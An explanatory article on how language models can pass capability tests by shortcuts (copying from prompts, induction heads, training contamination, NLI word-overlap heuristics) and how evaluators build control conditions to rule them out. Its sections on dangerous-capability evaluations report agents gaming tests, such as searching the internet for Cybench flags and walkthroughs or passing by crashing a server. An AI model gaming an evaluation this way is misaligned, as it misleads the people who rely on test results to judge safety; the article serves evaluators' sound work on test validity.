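# Shortcuts that let AI models pass capability tests, and how evaluators can rule them out

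## What does it mean to pass a test by a shortcut?

Companies and governments test language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find out what the models can do. They use the results to compare models, track progress and, for some abilities, decide whether a model is safe to release. The results support these uses only if the model answered by using the ability being tested, and often it can answer in other ways. It may find the answer in the text it is given, guess it from the phrasing of the question, recall it from training, or look it up during the test. Psychologists had the same problem with animals long before there were computers, and their best-known case is a horse.

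In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add, multiply, read, spell and know the calendar. Many people suspected fraud, but Hans also answered strangers while his owner was away, and in September a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, described the trials that followed that autumn. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the answers.

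Pfungst used blinders to test whether Hans needed to see the questioner. The horse answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not. Pfungst then found that questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and, when the count reached the number they were waiting for, jerked their heads up very slightly without noticing. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could then get any answer he liked. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, the horse tapped 14.

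### Competence, shortcuts and chance

In von Osten's yard, the target competence, meaning the ability a tester wants to measure, was arithmetic. Watching the questioner's head was a shortcut. A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer that does not use the target competence and would fail where only that competence helps. Hans's method failed when nobody in the yard knew the answer. An odd method of long division is not a shortcut, because it works on any division problem.

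A shortcut can take considerable skill. Hans was reacting to movements that a circus manager on the commission had missed. The same performance would have been a good result in a test of a horse's eyesight.

Chance level is the score that random guessing would get. It is 25% on questions with four options, and almost zero when the model must produce a long secret string. Pfungst attributed the horse's few unaided successes to chance. He also noticed that Hans tended to tap 3 whatever the question, so a correct 3 was weak evidence that Hans knew the answer.

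A score well above chance rules out pure guessing, but it leaves the strategy open. Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 four-option questions right. The first knows 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40, and 10 of the guesses come out right. The second knows nothing of the subject, but in 60 of the questions the correct option is noticeably the longest, so it picks that option there and guesses the rest. Both end at 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70. In general, if competence settles a share *k* of the items, a shortcut settles a share *s* of the remainder, and the model guesses what is left at chance level *c*, then

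expected score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*).

An evaluator cannot determine both *k* and *s* from a single score. Separating them takes a control condition, which is a changed version of the test in which the shortcut and the target competence would produce different results. Whispering the sum to Hans in two halves was a control of this kind. If the evaluator rewrites the options to be the same length, the first model should still score about 70 and the second should drop to about 25.

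A control condition has to remove the cue completely. Pfungst's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans got 72% of those trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right about half the time with his view supposedly blocked, which would have seemed to refute the correct explanation that he relied on visual cues.

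### Models, agents and decisions about danger

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting which token is likely to come next. The prompt is the text it starts from, which may include instructions, documents and a few solved examples as well as the question. The model learned to make these predictions from its training data, a vast collection of text that usually includes much of the public web. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so evaluators can give many models the same items.

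Some benchmarks test agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AIs that can plan towards goals, work through tasks with several uncertain steps and act on their environment, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent is usually a model running in a loop. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the model reads its record of the task so far and writes a command, a computer executes the command, and the output is added to the record for the next round. Evaluators use "transcript" to mean the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. A model that answers in one go can draw only on its prompt and training, but an agent can also search any file, server or website it can reach.

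A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a developer may use the result to decide whether to deploy a model, and a policy maker may use it to decide whether access to the model needs stricter control. An evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to the release of a harmful model, while one that is too strict holds back a useful model and can erode trust in the evaluation before a real risk appears. Developers do act on such findings. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic explained that it had restricted access because of the model's improved hacking ability, giving priority to partners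 who would use the model to secure their own systems.

### Three tests that recur

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair real software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, chosen from a larger set that 93 developers had screened. The agent receives a report and the code from before the repair, then edits the code. It passes if hidden tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. OpenAI used the benchmark as one measure of how far a model could act autonomously, a category in its framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. The research organisation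 Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests only knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to what would be hazardous, because publishing hazardous knowledge would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon.

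Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants exploit a weakness in a computer system to obtain a hidden string, the flag. One task is a login page with one-time passwords. Its files expose the username and password and contain a programming error that lets an attacker bypass the one-time password. Zhang and colleagues put a dummy flag in the agent's copy of the files and the real flag only on the server, so the agent cannot read the answer from its own copy. But a flag copied from a website still earns the same mark as one obtained by hacking, which makes Cybench a clear example of how shortcuts arise. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic considers the benchmark no longer informative enough about the strongest models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing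 existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that other tests designed to stay hard for years also reach their ceiling within months.

### Whose intent counts

A test is valid for a purpose when its results support the conclusion that people draw from them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), start from validity and define cheating as a model's use of a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule, because a solution is unintended if it goes against the evaluator's intent. According to NIST, whether the model understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome does not matter for measurement. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the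 spirit of its instructions as a separate problem, and an important one for anyone who uses the model for real work.

Hans fits this account well. His tapping was not evidence that he could do arithmetic, whether or not he or his owner meant to deceive anyone.

The same action can therefore be a shortcut in one test and legitimate in another. In an example that Gekker and colleagues discuss, a model receives code with a security flaw and must exploit the flaw to obtain hidden information. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can discover new flaws, recalling this one from training or reading about it online is a shortcut. If the evaluator wants to know what an attacker could do with the model's help, the test should allow online search, because real attackers have internet access and the scenario is less realistic without it. Evaluators have to name the target competence before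 anyone can call a solution a shortcut.

When a model passes a test by a shortcut, the test loses external validity, meaning that the result no longer carries over to situations outside the test. The shortcut also makes comparisons between models less reliable. NIST points out that a loophole penalises the model that keeps more closely to the intent of its instructions, though that model may be just as capable as the one ranked above it.

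A test can also be invalid because it rejects good work. In one item of the original SWE-bench, the hidden test required an exact warning message that the problem report never mentioned. OpenAI judged the item nearly impossible to solve from the information given. But a model that had seen the original repair could pass, so a pass is better evidence of exposure to the repair than of programming skill. A badly specified item can therefore understate the ability of most models and overstate the ability of the few that have already seen the answer.

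### Where a shortcut gets its answer

A test question might ask which of four reagents a laboratory procedure requires. A model could get the answer from any of four places.

The prompt may already contain the answer. A solved example above the question may use the same reagent, or an attached document may name it beside the procedure. The model can then copy the name without doing any chemistry. Copying is the right approach if the test is meant to measure whether a model can find a fact in a document, so here too, whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the ability being tested.

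The wording of the item may give the answer away. The writer may have phrased the correct option more carefully than the three wrong ones, or reused words from the question in it. A model that has learned such patterns from other tests can choose well without understanding the question or the options.

A model's training data may include the test question and its solution. OpenAI compares this to giving students an exam and its answers beforehand, since they may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them. This risk is highest for benchmarks made from public material, and SWE-bench Verified is made entirely from such material.

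Finally, an agent may be able to find the answer through the test environment, in a file, a later version of the same software or a website. Hamin and Edelman found agents searching the internet for Cybench flags and written walkthroughs of the challenges. They distinguish this from grader gaming, in which the agent passes without a right answer, for example by crashing a server with a generic attack when the task was to exploit one specific flaw. An answer can also leak through both the training data and the test environment. The repairs behind SWE-bench Verified are on the public web, so a model may have read them in training, and an agent with internet access may look them up during the test. Looking up a repair leaves a command in the transcript, but a model can write one from memory without leaving such a trace.

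## How does a model copy from its prompt, and which tests can copying pass?

Text often repeats itself, as when a news article reuses names or a program reuses variables. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Learning to copy therefore greatly improves a model's predictions during training, and the model still has that skill when it takes a test. If the prompt contains the answer, the model may be able to pass the item by copying alone.

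### The induction head, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every token, an attention head divides a total attention of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and it carries over information from the tokens that receive the most. Where a head attends and what it does with the information are learned in training, not programmed by people.

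In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how pairs of these heads copy text in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined the mechanism precisely and traced its development in 34 models. The name "induction head" comes from inductive reasoning, because the mechanism follows the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again.

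Suppose a prompt contains the made-up name "Zorin Vale", and each word is a single token. A few sentences later, "Zorin" appears again, and the model has to predict the next token.

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the current position. The position of "Vale" now carries a mark that amounts to "Zorin came before this".
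2. At the second "Zorin", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at "Vale" matches, so the head attends to "Vale".
3. The later head copies the identity of "Vale" into its output, which makes the model more likely to write "Vale" next.

Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and call only the head in the later layer an "induction head". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the rule requires two layers because B and the second A share no information at the start. Nothing about the word "Vale" connects it with "Zorin" until the earlier head adds the mark.

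The rule works for any A and B, even if the name Zorin Vale never appeared in the training data, and regardless of whether it refers to a person or a valley. An induction head would complete a password or the name of a reagent in the same way, which is why copying can substitute for many different abilities on tests.

The same token can be followed by different tokens at different points in a prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a passage that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentions the Alamo again and ends at the word "San". An induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in a later layer favoured "Antonio". Copying can therefore depend on context, so an evaluator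 cannot assume that a single decoy in the prompt will always mislead a model that copies.

### Why researchers measure copying on random tokens

A model may have a thousand attention heads, and researchers need a way to identify the ones that copy. This is hard to do with ordinary text, because a head that attends to "Francisco" after reading "San" may only reflect that "Francisco" often follows "San", whatever came earlier in the text.

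Olsson and colleagues ruled out that possibility by drawing tokens at random and then repeating the whole sequence. What a model learned in training about which words go together doesn't help it predict random tokens, so it can't predict the first half. In the second half, it can predict the next token only by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed.

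Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. For each head they calculate

induction score = Σᵢ attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) ÷ total attention,

and average the result over 1,000 such sequences. The term attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of attention that the head gives, at the second occurrence of a token, to whatever followed the first occurrence. In the short sequence K 7 Q K 7 Q, it is the attention from the second K to the first 7, and from the second 7 to the first Q. A perfect induction head scores close to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014.

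The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. Some heads attend to the right token but lower its probability.

### Copying a meaning instead of the exact words

Tokens are often fragments of words, so copying one token at a time can be a clumsy way to reproduce a long word, and it doesn't explain how a model can translate a word from its prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept-level heads, which copy a whole word or name at once. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", token-level heads attend to the word's first fragment, while concept-level heads attend to its last fragment, where the model tends to store the meaning of the complete word.

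To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues took a head's output from a prompt where the model could copy a word and inserted it into a prompt where it could not, just before the word's first fragment. They then checked whether the second fragment became more likely. A head that affects the second fragment from that position probably carries the whole word.

They then switched off each group of heads in Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by replacing the heads' outputs with their average outputs on unrelated text. Without its token-level heads, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate a list of words or give their synonyms. Without its concept-level heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but still copied nonsense tokens well. With either group switched off, it could still copy lists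 of ordinary English words, because the other group was enough. Two of the three other models behaved similarly, and the results for the third were less clear.

With 32 token-level heads switched off, Llama-2-7B also began to paraphrase. Given a literary sentence to copy, it left out a phrase and changed the word order but kept nearly the same meaning. Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8B began writing an equivalent one-line expression.

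To prevent copying, evaluators often reword the question so it no longer matches the document's wording. This blocks exact matching but may not prevent concept-level copying. For example, a model can match "needs refrigeration" in the question to "has to stay cold" in the document and copy the reagent's name, even if it has learned nothing about why the reagent spoils.

### How far does learning from examples depend on copying?

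Many tests put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the model's score on such a test its "few-shot" accuracy. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They found that the heads form during a short phase early in training, when models suddenly get much better at using earlier text. When they changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but as medium and correlational for large models. If they were right about large models, few-shot scores would partly measure copying.

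Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested the idea by training a model in a way that gave little reward for copying. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same stretch of text. If "Zorin Vale" appears twice, the second "Vale" stays in the text, but predicting it does not reduce the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 40 billion training tokens from the loss. For comparison, they trained a second model in the ordinary way. Both models had 1 billion parameters.

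HAPAX weakened copying. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Among tasks whose answers were in the prompt, 24 showed a statistically significant difference, and the HAPAX model did worse on 23 of them. It also had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its ten highest-scoring heads averaged 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model.

However, the HAPAX model often did better than the ordinary model on tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. It did better on 13 of the 21 such tasks where the two models differed significantly. It got 42.3% of capitals right, against 29.6% for the ordinary model, and 78.8% of past tenses, against 54.6%.

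In one of its large wins, the ordinary model classified the sentiment of a text correctly 64.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the HAPAX model. But a sentiment task has very few possible labels, so the right one has usually already appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never included the right answer, the HAPAX model did better on 24 of 25 tasks. They concluded that the ordinary model had sometimes done well by copying labels from the prompt.

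That control probably makes the HAPAX model look better than it is. When the right answer is missing from the examples, copying any of their labels gives a wrong answer, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage even if it understands the task no better. The HAPAX model seems to avoid repetition, since its accuracy at repeating natural text fell as training went on. The 13 wins out of 21 are better evidence, because the right answer could still appear among the examples in those comparisons.

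The experiment shows that a model can learn to infer a task from examples when its ability to copy is much weaker than usual. It does not show that a model could do so without copying at all, because one head in the HAPAX model still had an induction score near 100%. A stricter version of the method, which also left out tokens that merely resembled earlier ones, did worse than the ordinary model on 18 of 24 tasks, but this may have been because it ignored 52.5% of the training tokens and so lost much of the training signal.

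Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads in 12 models trained in the ordinary way, the largest with 7 billion parameters. A function vector head's output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital". To identify these heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy considerably. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as they kept the strongest function vector heads.

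Yin and Steinhardt trace much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. This measure depends heavily on repetition, because later tokens offer more chances to copy, and it turned out to be a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. Copying may still matter during training, since many function vector heads started out as induction heads. But good few-shot performance in a larger model is not in itself a sign of copying, so an evaluator has to check whether the examples contain the answer.

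### What switching heads off can and cannot show

Ablation means removing a component from a model. If a model fails without a certain group of heads, those heads seem to have contributed to its success. But a model may also fail simply because a large part of it is missing, so this inference needs a control.

Saanum and colleagues built sequences from blocks of random tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Here c is followed by a in the second block and by b in the third, so a model has to recognise which block it is in to copy the right next token. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences. Switching off all their induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off equally many randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little or no effect,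 so the number of missing heads cannot explain the drop.

The test consisted entirely of repeating patterns, though, and the ability it tested was itself a sophisticated form of copying. The result is good evidence that these models use induction heads to continue patterns, but it isn't evidence about how they answer a chemistry question.

A random control also leaves one problem unsolved, because a single head can act as both an induction head and a function vector head. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most models the strongest function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads may therefore also remove heads that help the model recognise the task, and a random selection will seldom include as many of these. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while sparing the strongest heads of the other type. Before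 they did so, removing induction heads had seemed to do more harm than removing random ones.

Strong induction activity also does not always improve a model's performance. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short sequences of repeated random tokens into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot results. Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, performance on a set of simple few-shot tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the model trained with the repeated sequences, it fell by 14.5%, compared with 2.6% for random heads. They suggest that training on the repeated sequences had created several heads that could replace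 one another. If so, an ablation can also underestimate how much a model copies, because the remaining heads take over.

Ablation can also overestimate how much a model relies on copying. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether short strings of letters followed a pattern, such as XHXH. Switching off three or more of the top induction heads reduced the share of patterned strings that the model recognised by about 75%. But they also found broken outputs, and a model that can no longer write a usable answer will fail any test, whether or not it had relied on copying.

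A shortage of induction heads doesn't rule out copying either. Godey and Artzi gave their models a separate component that can point to any earlier token and reproduce it. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, even though they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. An evaluator who judged copying ability by counting induction heads would have ranked the models wrongly.

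Internal evidence can thus show that a model can copy and, with careful controls, that its copying heads contribute to a certain kind of task. It cannot yet show whether a large model copied its answer to a particular question or worked it out. These researchers switched off heads in models with at most 13 billion parameters. The leading models are much larger, and outside evaluators can rarely inspect their internals, but they can change the question.

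### One item in two versions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can work backwards from a deadline. The prompt is a page of workshop notes that includes the sentences "The Halden pump needs 40 minutes to warm up before a test. Today's test begins at 09:30." The model has to complete the instruction "Start the Halden pump at", and the right answer is 08:50.

In version 1, the notes also contain the line "Start the Halden pump at 08:50." An induction head can match the words of the instruction and copy the time that followed them, which lets the model pass without subtracting anything.

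In version 2, that line reads "Start the Morrow pump at 08:20". The right answer is still 08:50, but it no longer appears anywhere on the page. A model that matches the words "pump at" and copies the time that follows them will answer 08:20, while a model that subtracts 40 minutes from 09:30 will answer 08:50 in both versions.

Version 2 is a control condition because copying and the target competence now lead to different answers. A model that answers 08:20 has probably copied, while 09:10 looks like a subtraction mistake. A model that copies more selectively might skip the decoy, because the Morrow pump is a different machine, and copy 09:30, the only other time on the page. The evaluator should therefore look at all the wrong answers, not just the decoy. Because one item proves little, an evaluator would need many pairs, with different times and decoys, and would compare the scores on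 the two versions.

### Example prompts that contain the answer

Solved examples in a prompt can help a model guess the answer, as in Şahin and colleagues' sentiment task. With five examples and two possible labels, the right label will almost always appear in the prompt, which narrows the model's choice to words already there without showing which is right. If most of the examples also happen to share a label, a model can beat chance by repeating the most common one. An evaluator can balance the labels or, as Şahin and colleagues did, use examples whose answers differ from the answer to the question. The second method creates another cue, because a model could learn that the right answer is never among the examples.

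A model can also copy answers from a passage. In LAMBADA, a standard benchmark, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and that word has often appeared earlier in the passage. When Godey and Artzi added their copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters, LAMBADA scores rose by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, the largest gain on any of the seven benchmarks they compared. A model can even pass a memory test by copying, if the text it should recall is still in the prompt.

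### Finding a sentence in a long document

Developers advertise models that can read hundreds of pages at once, and evaluators often test this by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asking about it. As *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out, the needle is usually unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find. The question also tends to repeat the needle's words, which is when an induction head works best.

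Godey and Artzi's experiment shows that such a test may require little beyond copying. They hid a seven-digit number in documents of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model that could attend directly only to the most recent 256 tokens retrieved the number 14.3% of the time, while a model of the same design with the copying component retrieved it 99.4% of the time. Yet the component raised the score only from 13.8% to 16.1% on BABILong, which spreads the facts of simple reasoning puzzles through long texts. The retrieval result alone could therefore mislead an evaluator into thinking that the model had learned to read long documents.

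NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching") is a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025 to remove this advantage. The question and the needle share as few words as possible. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the needle by matching words from the question, so it has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

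This is much harder for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answers 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly at a length of 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On QA-1, a more conventional question-answering test, its accuracy falls from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. Qwen3-4B's accuracy falls from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa and from 85.2% to 75.4% on QA-1.

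The difference between the two tests reflects more than copying, because a model can fail a NoLiMa question by not knowing where the Semper Opera House is, and QA-1 requires no such fact. But the model's knowledge of Dresden does not change when the document gets longer, so missing knowledge cannot explain the drop from 36.7% to 17.2%. The same study also used the question to guide how Qwen2.5-7B handles token positions, which raised the score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. This change added no knowledge of opera houses, so many of the original failures must have come from not finding the needle or not using it.

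A model can still answer a NoLiMa question correctly by guessing among the people named in the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version with documents of up to a million characters, in which the model must also cite the sentence that supports its answer. Some items include a second sentence that contradicts world knowledge. For the Dresden question, this sentence might place the opera house in Hamburg. A model that relies on the document would then answer differently from one that relies on what it learned in training.

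A model can still copy when a test avoids shared words between the question and the needle. Feucht and colleagues' concept-level heads can carry a word's meaning into different wording, and the name "Yuki" in the answer still comes straight from the needle. NoLiMa removes the shared words that would make the needle easy to find. Shared words can mislead in other tests too, for instance by making one sentence seem to follow logically from another.

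### Bug reports that state their own fix

People who report bugs are often programmers, and some of the reports in SWE-bench, the larger collection that SWE-bench Verified comes from, include the solution. A report might read: "The variance is wrong for small samples. The function divides by n, but it should divide by n − 1." The agent still has to find the right line and edit it without breaking anything, but it does not have to work out what is wrong.

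*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined the successful repairs of an early agent, SWE-Agent running on GPT-4. For 32.67% of them, the report or the comments on it contained the solution. Another 31.08% were doubtful because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong repair. Removing both groups of problems lowered the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. Copying cannot account for the whole drop, because the weak tests also let through wrong repairs. Finding a solution in the report doesn't prove that the agent needed it either. To find out, an evaluator could delete the solution, keep the description of the problem and run the agent again.

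These items belong in a test of how many incoming reports an agent can handle, but a test of whether it can diagnose a fault should leave them out or score them separately.

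## Why can word overlap give the right answer to a question about meaning?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Suppose the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that at least three people are on the dock and contradicts the claim that she takes no money for the sticks. The claim that she is supporting her family is neutral, because the premise neither supports it nor rules it out.

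These tests are meant to measure whether a model can work out what a text implies, which many researchers saw as a good test of general language understanding. Most of the early work used two large datasets. SNLI has about 550,000 pairs based on photo captions, and MNLI has about 425,000 based on fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. For both, online crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

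### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same approach on ten datasets and clearly beat the most common label on six. On one of them their model scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which saw both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

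The workers' habits explain much of this. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something or describe an incompatible activity, so "nobody" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. For an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or a detail, which made it longer. SNLI's instructions probably also contributed. Their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment.

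Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into an easy set, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard set, which it had mislabelled. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But 72.7% is still far above chance, and items with giveaway words may also be simpler in other ways.

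*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested the conclusion more directly by editing premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis, which contained a cue to the original label, stayed the same. Models trained on full pairs still used the premise, even when a strong cue in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such cues varies with the task and the dataset. A high hypothesis-only score therefore means a model could pass much of the test without the premise, but a particular model may pass it in another way.

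### Three rules that usually work

Crowd workers also left a cue that involves both sentences. The easiest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answers "entailment" whenever it sees complete overlap will be right on about 96% of those pairs.

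In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models learn three such rules, which they called heuristics. All three lead to the answer "entailment".

| Heuristic | A premise entails… | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
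| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it.

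These rules usually give the right answer on ordinary training data. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time. For the narrower heuristics, the counts were 1,274 against 72 and 1,004 against 58. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning one more rule, that such pairs are contradictions, and the heuristic is then right for 94% of the remaining examples. All these examples make up about 0.6% of the training set, so learning the correct grammar instead would reduce a model's training loss very little.

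McCoy and colleagues built a control condition called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They then tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, an early transformer that had first been trained on a large amount of general text. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent, where chance level is 50%.

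| Model | MNLI test | Overlap right | Subsequence right | Constituent right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) points out that a model that always followed the heuristics would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so an evaluator has to report the scores for the two halves separately.

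The sentences were difficult for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right overall, with 75% on items where the answer was entailment and 77% on items where it was not. Three linguists averaged 97%. If the non-entailment items, where the heuristics fail, were simply harder, crowd workers should have done worse on them.

BERT's design did not prevent it from doing well on HANS either. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100% in all six categories and did no worse on MNLI. Some of this improvement came from new shortcuts. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences where the overlap heuristic fails, but none where it works. BERT then got the wrong answer on every passive example where the heuristic works, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

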